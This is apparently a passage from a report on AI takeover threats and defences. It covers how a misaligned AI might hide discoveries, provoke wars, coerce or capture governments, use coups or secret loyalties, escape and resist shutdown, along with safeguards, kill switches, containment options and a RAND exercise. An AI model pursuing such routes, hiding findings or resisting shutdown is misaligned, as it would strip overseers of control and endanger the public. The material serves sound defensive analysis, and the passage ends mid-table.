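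Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors who overthrew the Aztec empire. But besides their technology, the Spanish had the help of many thousands of local allies, and smallpox had killed a large part of the Aztec population. An AI system with better weapons might likewise still need people willing to fight on its side.

### Nuclear forces and the time it takes to build things

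A country that wants to disarm a nuclear rival has to destroy almost all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once. In a made-up example, suppose the rival keeps ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one before it can fire. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one survives. A single submarine could destroy many cities. Even with a 99% chance against each submarine, the chance that at least one survives would be about 10%. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation.

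These chances would not be independent if a single discovery made all the submarines visible. A country with several kinds of nuclear force is safer, because the attacker would need a separate breakthrough against each kind.

Hardware also takes time to build, however quickly AI can design it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival has 500 missiles and the leader wants 1,000 interceptors for each, or 500,000 altogether. If the leader's factories start by making 100 a month, they will need nearly five years if they double their output every six months, or just over a year if they double it every month. A rival that was six months behind could use that time to develop its own systems, build more missiles or attack the factories.

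This delay helps the rival less if AI research keeps accelerating, because the leader could be much further ahead by the time the factories are ready. The delay is also much shorter for military software, such as the cyberweapon that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, or better control programs for drones that an army already owns. Rapid military dominance is therefore most plausible below the nuclear level, where it would not be decisive.

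Rivals might attack a large AI project before they know whether it will succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states could sabotage such a project fairly easily, through methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, so a state that tried for a monopoly would invite an attack. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Deterrence of this kind depends on rivals noticing the project in time, and a rival that overestimated the danger might start a war over a project that would have failed.

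*The three main doctrines* describes a school of thought, held by some experts, that expects AI to replace a great deal of human work but never to produce military technology that lets one country prevail over all the others.

### When the AI acts for itself

Most of these arguments are about states, and assume that the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it. The argument about research applies almost unchanged even if they can't, because the AI system doing the research would probably understand a new weapon before anyone else did, and might be able to hide what it had found.

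The argument about industry applies less well to an AI system acting against people's wishes. A government can build factories openly, test weapons on its own territory and pay for both with taxes. Such an AI system would have to conceal the work, get a government to do it, or wait until robots could replace the workers. Any of these would take time, and concealment would be especially hard for something as large as a national missile defence.

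Nuclear deterrence may protect people less against an AI system than against a state. A government holds back because it fears losing its cities and people, but a misaligned AI might not care about either. If copies of the AI were running in several countries, no government could threaten them without also threatening its neighbours or its own country. Deterrence also requires knowing who attacked, so an AI system that provoked two countries into fighting each other might never face retaliation.

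The easiest route may therefore be to take control of a government. An AI system that controlled a nuclear state's leadership would also control its army, factories and nuclear deterrent, and other countries would have the same reasons as before not to attack.

### Threatening mass harm

An AI system that could not defeat the world's armies might try to frighten governments into obeying. *The three main doctrines* notes that a state with a decisive advantage could stop rival AI projects with threats instead of fighting. Threats might also work for a much less powerful AI system, because it would only need to be able to do harm that people can't bear. In the strategy-stealing example, people gave in to avoid destruction.

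Making people obey by threatening them is difficult. In 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin. Threats tend to work better at stopping people from acting than at making them give something up. An AI system seeking lasting power would have to make people give up a great deal.

For an AI system's threat to work, the people it threatened would have to believe both that it could do the harm and that it would hold back if they obeyed. To prove its ability, the system might have to reveal itself or carry out a smaller attack that united governments against it. The people threatened would also have little reason to trust a promise from a system that planned to become too strong to resist. If the system still needed people to run its power stations, carrying out the threat would harm it too. It would also have to keep every armed government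 obedient, because any one that refused might be able to attack its data centres.

Even so, a failed threat could be catastrophic. An AI system that expected people to shut it down anyway would have less to lose by carrying out the threat.

### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers who suggested requiring several people to approve dangerous actions, also led the study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. This test is very strict, since a disease that killed 99.99% of people would not count as causing extinction. More than 800,000 people would survive, and a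 few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

RAND researchers examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or deliberate heating of the planet with industrial gases, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusions. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not rule out extinction from a pandemic, but could not determine whether it was a likely risk. They found that deliberate heating was "a true extinction threat", although it was unclear what AI would contribute. They also concluded that none of these outcomes could happen by accident, and that anyone who wanted to cause one would face major obstacles.

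The overall finding is that extinction would be very hard to bring about but is not out of the question, which is less reassuring than the starting hypothesis. This finding does not directly address whether an AI system could take control, because ruling people does not require killing them all, and a ruler usually has good reasons not to.

Critics made this point in a published reply. In May 1940, German bombers killed around a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The Netherlands had about nine million people, but its army surrendered the same day. The critics also argued that an AI system that had already gained control could cause extinction later, by any method and at its own pace, so the difficulty of doing it in one attack provides little protection. They also objected that a superintelligence might not limit itself to the three methods the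 researchers chose.

The Rotterdam example supports the claim that takeover requires far less killing than extinction. But the German army was already in the country, and had soldiers and officials to run it afterwards. An AI system without its own forces might win a surrender but be unable to enforce it.

RAND researchers listed four things an AI system would need to cause human extinction. It would need some of them much less if its goal were only control.

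| What the AI needs | To kill everyone | To take control |
|---|---|---|
| A motive | The aim of causing extinction | Any goal that power would help it achieve |
| Command of physical systems | Enough to reach even isolated survivors | Enough to defeat or intimidate armed states |
| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | Until it is too late to stop | Until it is strong enough to act openly |
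| The ability to operate without people | Essential | Unnecessary while people keep working for it |

Motive is probably the largest difference between causing human extinction and taking control. Very few goals require extinction, but money, computers and freedom from interference would help with almost any goal. Unlike extinction, though, taking control would require people to keep obeying the system, perhaps for many years.

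### Who could refuse an order?

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might have refused.

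Suppose, using invented figures, that an illegal order has to pass through 50 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, and that one alarm is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI systems that always obey replace 45 of the people, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Real soldiers influence each other, so their refusals are not independent, but an army made up mostly of obedient machines would still be easier to misuse.

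Davidson describes three versions of the threat in Wiblin's interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025). A group might turn an existing army against its government, a private organisation might build its own AI-controlled armed force, or an elected leader might use AI to remove the limits on their power. Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI systems during development, which would make any of these hard to detect.

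The people in these scenarios use AI as a tool, but much of the argument also applies to an AI system acting for itself. Once machines do the work of soldiers and officials, whoever controls the machines, whether a general, a programmer or the AI, no longer needs anyone's consent. The main difference is that a president who attempts a coup already has legal authority and loyal supporters, whereas an AI system would first have to gain a position from which it could give orders.

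Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might do so more reliably than frightened soldiers. This would work only if the AI judged correctly which orders were illegal, and a misaligned system could use its right to refuse as a way to resist people. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same decision, so replacing 50 soldiers with 50 copies may leave only one chance for an objection instead of 50.

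One reader of *AI-enabled coups* worried that leaders might respond to the danger by putting allies in charge of AI companies instead of adding safeguards, so that anyone who seized power would be on their side. Measures that spread authority among courts, legislatures and several companies would be harder to abuse in this way than measures that rely on one trusted supervisor.

### Human authority over weapons

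The American and Chinese governments both said in November 2026 that people should stay in control of AI. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), had one line on the subject, in which Xi said the countries should work together to prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remained under human control.

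Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent described it as covering "any military decisions" but also as covering "major military actions". The second wording would leave AI free to take smaller actions. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details, and on the same day rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) called the agreement on military actions "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation.

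Requiring human approval may also achieve little. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike, and no information except what the AI provides, is not really making the decision. To have real authority, the officer would need time, a separate source of information and the freedom to refuse without being punished. Missile defences often have to react too quickly for that, so governments would have to decide in advance what those systems may do.

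Neither country could easily check that the other was keeping its promise, because an inspector can't tell from the outside whether a weapon's software waits for human approval. But keeping people in charge also protects a government from its own weapons, so it has a reason to do this even if its rival cheats. Thorbecke similarly argues that Beijing has little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten the Communist Party's grip on power. Governments still face pressure to stop requiring human approval, because an army that waits for it may lose to a faster one that doesn't.

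If an AI system launched an attack that nobody had ordered, a working communication channel would let its government say so before the other side retaliated. This could prevent a disaster if the other government believed the message. China and the US agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that their militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

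### Separate command systems

Armed forces can keep their command systems separate to limit how much any one AI system could take over. If the navy, the air force and the nuclear forces used separate networks and different AI models, a system that gained control of one would not automatically control the others. Commanders could also keep the AI that interprets warning signals separate from any AI that controls weapons, so that no single system could both fabricate a warning and fire weapons in response.

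Keeping military AI systems separate makes an army slower and less coordinated, so commanders will be tempted to connect everything. Several systems also cost more to buy and maintain than one. Different models might share the same faults, so separation protects better against an intruder than against a flaw that every developer has introduced. Keeping some forces under people who can operate without AI would help against both.

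### Equipment, materials and public health

Many weapons need equipment or materials that also have civilian uses. Governments can license these dual-use goods and require sellers to check their customers. Hendrycks and colleagues cite existing controls on nuclear material and on ingredients for chemical weapons, as well as companies that make DNA to order and screen requests for known pathogens. They want governments to track advanced AI chips in a similar way, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and other rogue actors.

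These controls could also hinder an AI system, because it would have to get physical goods from somewhere. A seller can refuse an order that looks dangerous without knowing whether an AI is behind it. The checks would help much less if the system was working through a government or laboratory that already had permission to buy what it wanted. They also delay legitimate research, so regulators have to concentrate on the few items that matter most.

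Public-health preparedness works even if every earlier safeguard has failed. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, because these would lower the risk of extinction whether or not AI was the cause. Early detection, stocks of protective equipment and the ability to make vaccines quickly would reduce deaths in an attack, so an AI system would have less to threaten people with. Health services would also need to do this work without the most advanced AI, or people might come to depend on an AI system for cures, as they do on Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

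## Can critical systems be made secure against a far more capable attacker?

Most defences get weaker as attackers get cleverer, because a clever attacker can deceive more guards and find flaws that testers missed. But no amount of intelligence lets anyone send a signal faster than light, or recover a message from data that doesn't contain it. RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building security on limits like these, which would apply even to a superintelligence. They hypothesise that such safeguards are feasible and could be good enough, though not perfect.

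Safeguards of this kind protect the target, so they work regardless of who runs the attacking AI or what its goals are. They could help against a misaligned system, a terrorist with a downloaded model, or a company trying to seize power. Safe training, by contrast, affects only the systems whose developers use it.

### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for limits in computational complexity (how much work a problem takes), information theory (what anyone can learn from given data) and the manipulation of the physical world. They build on Geist and Moon's RAND working paper *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which sets out a preliminary framework for identifying limits on general AI. Gruetzemacher takes from that work the idea that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if they can design systems that rely on constraints it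 can't overcome.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists physical limits that include the speed of light and Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. An attacker guessing a 256-bit encryption key faces 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Even if each guess erased only one bit, trying every key on an ordinary computer at room temperature would take more than a trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. Greater intelligence doesn't lower this figure, but it applies only to this method. A quantum computer would need far fewer steps, and an attacker who discovered a mathematical shortcut might need hardly any.

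Defenders should not count on limits in computer chips, neural networks or training data for security, since someone could overcome them with a better chip or a new kind of algorithm. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), these limits could stall AI progress long before it produces an optimal reasoner, though even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

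Other limits hold for every possible computer program. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of the halting problem. If a program could always predict whether any other program will eventually stop, someone could write a second program that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". Either prediction would be wrong, so no such predictor can exist, however much computing power it has.

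A code based on an undecidable problem, such as the halting problem, could still be broken, because the proof only rules out a method that works for every program, and an attacker only has to break the particular code in use. Zhang's sample encryption scheme also assumes that a certain calculation is hard to reverse, which no impossibility proof guarantees. The halting problem restricts defenders too, because no tool can decide correctly for every program whether it will ever do something harmful.

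*10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar point about computational complexity, whose results are mainly about fully general solutions. For example, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a long list of places, but in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 points. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in intelligence may bring a disproportionate gain. These are good reasons to doubt that complexity will keep AI weak, but they are less of a problem for Vermeer and Heitzenrater's argument, which only requires a few problems to stay hard in the particular form defenders choose.

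### Building a safeguard from a limit

Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four concepts from security engineering: primitives, protocols, practices and threat models. The one-time pad, an old encryption method, illustrates all four.

A primitive is a basic building block that rests on mathematics or physics. For example, suppose Alice wants to send Bob the digit 4, and they already share a random secret digit, 9. Alice adds the two to get 13, drops the 1, and sends 3. Bob sees that 3 is less than 9, so he puts the 1 back to get 13, then subtracts 9 to get 4. Anyone who intercepts the 3 learns nothing about the message, because each of the ten possible messages would produce a 3 with a different secret digit, and all ten secret digits are equally likely. A longer message needs a new random secret digit for each digit sent. More intelligence doesn't help an attacker, because the message can't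 be worked out from the intercepted digits alone.

A protocol is a set of rules for combining primitives, such as how Alice and Bob exchange the random digits and confirm each other's identity. Practices add the real-world constraints that keep a protocol usable, such as how to store the pad and when to destroy each page. A threat model specifies what the attacker can do.

A system can fail even if its cryptographic primitive is perfect. One-time pads are mathematically unbreakable only if no page is used twice. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union produced some pads with duplicate pages, which eventually let American and British codebreakers read parts of nearly 3,000 messages.

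### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's main example, an AI called AIvan tries to intercept a message between Alice and Bob. AIvan's abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob respond by adding successive layers of defence.

| Defence | What it prevents | What AIvan would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the keys offline | Stealing them over a network | A way to act where the keys are |
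| Use a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals | Picking up stray signals from outside | Physical access or human help |
| Use encryption designed to resist quantum computers | Breaking older encryption with a quantum computer | A new mathematical discovery |
| Use a truly random one-time pad | Breaking the encryption with better mathematics or more computing power | The pad, or the message in unencrypted form |

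The first two layers force AIvan to act in the physical world, where it may have to wait for people and is more likely to leave evidence. The strength of the third is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how difficult the discovery needed to get past it would be. AI is already helping make discoveries of this kind. Zhang cites July 2026 research from Anthropic in which AI improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Neither attack compromised a system in use.

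The one-time pad removes this uncertainty, but it has to be as long as all the messages it protects combined, and someone has to deliver it safely in advance. That might be practical for a few vital commands, but not for most of the internet's traffic. The pad also protects only secrecy. AIvan could still block the message, and Bob would need another method to check that nobody had altered it.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect each layer to increase the time, computing power or energy AIvan needs, and to make detection more likely. Defenders would then have more time to notice the attack and respond. Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers inspect a system every 30 days and that an inspection always exposes an attack in progress. An attack that takes 3 days has a 10% chance of coinciding with an inspection. If extra layers make it take 15 days, the chance rises to 50%. Inspecting the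 system every 6 days would also raise the chance to 50%, without any extra layers. If nobody inspects the system, the extra layers only delay AIvan's success.

### Making recovery possible

Gruetzemacher applies this approach to situations in which people have already lost control of an AI system. In one form of resilience in Gruetzemacher's framework, experts first identify all the situations in which regaining control would be impossible, then change the conditions so that it becomes possible, even if still extremely costly.

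The experts would list the conditions that must continue to hold for people to be able to recover. Gruetzemacher gives two examples of such conditions. "Developers will train AI safely" could not be on the list, because the exercise assumes that control has already been lost.

One proposal is to make autonomous robots stop working unless they regularly receive cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure that people control. The robots' hardware or built-in firmware would enforce this, so an attacker who took over the rest of their software could not switch the check off. People could then stop the robots by no longer authorising them, without having to reach them.

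If robots need a new permit every 24 hours to keep operating, and renewals are spread evenly through the day, half would stop within 12 hours of people refusing new permits, and the rest within 24. One-hour permits would stop them all within an hour, but a two-hour fault in the system that issues permits would also stop every robot, including any that were driving ambulances. The keys used to issue permits would become a valuable target, so no single person should control them.

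Manufacturers would have to build safeguards into robots before selling them. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They worry most about advanced AI in robots that can move around easily, handle objects skilfully and run AI on their own computers. They recommend designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialised robots, requiring specified levels of security and banning combinations of abilities that are too dangerous. A robot that can only wash dishes, for example, is not much use to an attacker. But they found few, if any, comprehensive restrictions that would not threaten economic competitiveness, because general-purpose robots are valuable largely for the versatility that makes them dangerous.

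Gruetzemacher's other example is a physical mechanism for quickly shutting down all large-scale energy generation and distribution, which nobody could bypass through cyber means alone. Two people would have to authenticate themselves physically before restarting the power. Many nuclear reactors already have a shutdown system that relies on gravity. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and when someone cuts the current, the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. Once the current is cut, hacking the control software can't stop the rods from falling. A whole country's power supply is much harder to protect this way, because it has thousands of separate sites, and the shutdown would also have to cover data centres' own large generators.

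A shutdown control could also make blackouts easier to cause, for example if someone deceived its operators. The control may still be worth having, because people can recover from a short blackout but might not recover from losing every way to cut an AI system's power.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that both examples have limitations and need much more technical detail. The examples also assume that systems which are secure today would resist a superintelligence, which is close to what Vermeer and Heitzenrater are trying to establish. Gruetzemacher suggests asking many experts to make an exhaustive list of routes and keep it up to date, but it is unclear which organisation could manage this. Like any such list, theirs might be incomplete, but requirements that the routes share, such as electricity, should be fairly easy to identify.

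Gruetzemacher also says that policymakers must design these measures for AI attackers as well as human ones. A group of saboteurs might have enough people to attack ten power stations at once, while an AI system with many copies could attack thousands.

### Safeguards that people have already beaten

Critics of the RAND paper object that people have already got past many of the safeguards it favours. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that was not connected to the internet. Shielding and encryption can fail if someone with access helps the attacker, and limiting how much data can leave a system may not help if the attacker needs to send only a little data. The critics argue that if humans could defeat these safeguards, nobody should expect the safeguards to stop a superintelligence.

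Stuxnet shows that attackers can breach a system even when it is separated from the internet, but Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim only that safeguards make attacks harder. Stuxnet fits that claim fairly well. Most experts attribute it to the American and Israeli governments, which seem to have spent years on it. The attack was eventually discovered, and Iran replaced the roughly 1,000 centrifuges it had lost.

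However, an attack that takes two governments a lot of effort might take a superintelligence little. If an attack requires 1,000 days of expert work, and the work is easy to divide, 1,000 copies of an AI system could do it in a day. More copies would not speed up a delivery or a guard's weekly visit, and no number of copies could break a one-time pad. The objection is therefore strongest against safeguards that attackers can defeat mainly through skilled work.

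The RAND paper also suggests that many existing safeguards might be enough to keep out an AI of any intelligence. This claim is much harder to defend, because current models, which are not superintelligent, have already broken into AISI's hardened test network.

### The time it takes to upgrade

Engineers would have to evaluate these safeguards thoroughly and repeatedly, which could take years. If AI went from human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, only the safeguards already in place would matter. This objection holds even if defences need not be perfect, because an imperfect safeguard still has to be installed before it can hinder an attacker.

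AI could make some of the work much faster. By 2009, researchers had proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its designers specified. It had only about 8,700 lines of code, but the proof took around 20 person-years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make such proofs practical for much more software. The proofs would eliminate whole classes of flaws, though not every risk. They would help less with physical upgrades such as shutdown switches, which someone still has to install at each power station.

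Avoiding a vulnerability is quicker than removing one. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, recommends limiting AI's authority over high-risk or irreversible actions. People should be able to see what the AI is doing, reverse its decisions and manage without it. A power company that hasn't yet let AI run its grid can follow much of this advice immediately, but one that has already dismissed its operators would first have to hire and train new ones.

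### The number of systems to protect

The critics also doubt that anyone could protect enough systems. In one of their scenarios, an AI system kills 1% of the world's population, or more than 80 million people, and frightens the rest into submission. Preventing this could mean protecting weapons, food, water, power stations, vehicles and much else. Surrounding all of them with layers of careful people seems unrealistic.

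This is a serious problem for the RAND hypothesis, because making one target harder to attack doesn't help much if the attacker can choose another. Alice and Bob have only one message to protect, so their example shows that strong protection may be possible for something small and important, but not that it is feasible for a whole society.

Securing a large number of machines may be easier than it looks. If a million robots share one design, their manufacturer can secure all the new ones with a single change, although a flaw in the design would also affect them all. Gruetzemacher suggests starting with the easiest improvements. Defenders could also prioritise preventing whatever would make recovery impossible. Hijacked cars could kill thousands of people without giving an AI system lasting control, so a government that mainly wanted to prevent domination might protect the power supply first.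 If it wanted to prevent mass deaths, it would also have to protect the cars and many other things.

### Science that nobody has discovered yet

A superintelligence might also discover new science that makes today's safeguards irrelevant, as nuclear physics did to many older defences. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Twelve years later, the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. The bombs obeyed the conservation of energy, but Rutherford had badly misjudged what people could build. Defenders can therefore rely on a well-tested physical law much more safely than on an expert's opinion that something is too difficult.

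But physical laws only help against attacks they rule out, and they don't rule out a new disease or a better drone. In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's scenario, Alice and Bob have a good defence even if AIvan invents new physics, because they only want to keep a message secret. New physics might help AIvan get hold of the pad, but without the pad, the intercepted data would not contain enough information to recover the message.

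No method of protecting a city has a mathematical guarantee of security like that of a one-time pad. Controls on dual-use goods could still slow an attacker, but they depend on people to enforce them, and a superintelligence would be much more likely to get around people than to break provably secure encryption.

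## Could an AI system be contained after it had escaped human control?

People could probably contain an escaped AI system that was running in a few known places if they acted quickly. A system that had spread around the world would be much harder to contain, because stopping it would mean shutting down infrastructure that people also need. Nobody has had to contain an escaped AI system yet, so most of the evidence comes from legal analysis, technical assessments and exercises.

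### What people could shut down

According to Gruetzemacher, an advanced AI system would need five kinds of infrastructure to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electricity. Containment cuts the system off from one or more of these so that it can no longer act freely, but doesn't have to destroy it.

The list runs roughly from the least to the most harmful shutdown. Closing one data centre would interrupt the services it runs, many of which could move elsewhere. Shutting down a country's networks would stop card payments and most deliveries. Cutting off the electricity would do all of that and also stop water pumps, refrigerators and heating. Electricity is the most effective thing to cut because the other four depend on it, but almost everything that keeps people alive also depends on it.

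The harm may also rise suddenly. Gruetzemacher thinks authorities are unlikely ever to need to close just two or three data centres, since a system running in more than one would probably be running in many. If they couldn't tell which ones, they might have to shut down whole regions, including many unaffected computers.

Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes, according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

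| Class | How far it reaches | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic off switches, limits on how fast AI can act, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Many data centres, networks or robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns, denying the system computing power, joint action with other countries |
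| 2 | Critical infrastructure across a country or more | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and factories, despite catastrophic harm |

Some Class 0 tools are already on sale. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes one from the software company MuleSoft. The tool lets an operator stop a single request, one AI agent or a whole company's account, and it blocks the passwords and permissions the agent was using.

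As a rule of thumb, Gruetzemacher suggests moving up a class when the incident is doing about as much damage as the next class of containment would. This would work for something like a spreading computer failure, where the damage is visible and grows steadily, but badly for a system that did little harm until it was ready to do a great deal. Against such a system, leaders would have to act on the damage they expected, and Gruetzemacher does reserve Class 2 for cases where people are about to lose power altogether.

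### Circuit breakers for accidents, escalation against adversaries

People can lose control of AI systems that are not trying to escape. For example, thousands of trading programs might react to each other so quickly that nobody could step in. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents like this. They disconnect the systems from each other, give people time to find out what went wrong, and are easy to reset.

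Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have circuit breakers. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. Gruetzemacher says a circuit breaker for AI should disconnect the system if the breaker fails.

An adversary is an AI system that deliberately works against human control, so an automatic reset could let it start again. For this case, Gruetzemacher recommends a ladder of increasingly severe steps, each needing approval from someone more senior. Every step stays in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. Nuclear strategists developed similar ladders during the Cold War, partly to signal resolve to the other side, but this one is mainly meant to keep the response proportionate and make clear who may order it.

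Circuit breakers are also much easier to introduce. Companies and regulators could install many of them now, whereas a plan to shut down a country's networks needs national security approval.

In the first few hours, people may not know whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to tell. They may reconnect everything too soon if they mistake an adversary for an accident, or keep hospitals offline for days because of a software fault if they make the opposite mistake. A sensible compromise would be to let the circuit breakers act first but have a person decide when to reset them.

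Gruetzemacher also counts gradual dependence on AI as an accidental loss of control. Circuit breakers seem a poor remedy for it, because there may be no sudden event to trigger them.

### Who could order a shutdown?

According to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, the American government could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system. The study describes six increasingly severe steps, and private companies control the first four. First the developer monitors the system, then the developer or a cloud company revokes its access to networks and accounts, the developer shuts down the model, and the data centre's operator closes the building. Only after that would authorities compel internet companies to disconnect the building, or have it cut off from the electricity grid.

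If the companies refuse to act, the government's most realistic option is to go to court, which takes time. Cutting off grid power is a weak fallback because data centres have backup supplies. In two recent events, data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. Officials would also have to find the building where the system is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training sites.

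Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can identify. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles to shutting it down. The law therefore matters most in moderate cases, where a small, early shutdown could also avoid the need for a much larger one.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congress is considering, would help. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had gone rogue during a security test. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated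 by US House lawmakers*, 2026). By late November, Lieu had become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted Congress to enact these powers before its session ended (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The bill's requirement for developers partly addresses this problem. But a developer can switch off only the computers it controls, and some customers run licensed copies of a model on their own or rented machines.

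### Three last resorts

Containing a system that had already spread worldwide might require more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assessed three options that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect, and found none of them dependable.

One way to attack an escaped AI system's computers would be with an electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear weapon produces when it explodes high above the Earth. The pulse can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that it might take about 150 explosions to expose a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse. Nobody knows how much damage this would do to computers, because buildings and surge protection weaken the effect, and the only realistic test would be to set off a weapon. Other nuclear powers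 might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. Even without retaliation, the pulse could harm people more than the AI system, by destroying the power and communications they needed to fight it.

Another option is to shut down the global internet, but it has no single off switch. More than 1,000 exchange points and many private links connect its networks, and companies operate or plan more than 600 undersea cables. The American government has no direct authority over most of the organisations involved. Vermeer thinks a temporary, partial shutdown may be feasible, but it would disrupt banks, emergency services and industrial controls. A shutdown would also do no more than hold the AI system back. People would still have to find and remove it, and organise this without the internet.

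The last option is to use specialised AI against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs with advanced hacking abilities that would spread between computers, adapt themselves to each one, and use up the computing power the rogue system needed. Another of Vermeer's proposals is a "hunter/killer AI" that would find the system and delete it. These seem more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Its large advantage would be that its owners could give it entire data centres, while the rogue system would have to take computing power from other people.

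Combining several options could help, but they might interfere with each other. A hunter needs working networks to reach the computers it is meant to clean, and a pulse could destroy the data centres it runs on. Vermeer's example of a layered response starts with the AI tools, then moves to the internet shutdown, and uses the pulse only as a last resort.

Vermeer deliberately excluded more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and any that would require long negotiations with other countries. The study is therefore good evidence that one country could not rely on a last-minute response, but much weaker evidence about containment planned jointly by several countries. Vermeer concludes that such planning could provide better options, and that preventing the crisis matters most.

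### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has used role-playing to explore what American officials might do in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that RAND designed for 10 to 16 people. Participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

In the first of two turns, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It had targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents had no known motive and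 did not communicate.

What participants wanted to do in the first turn depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
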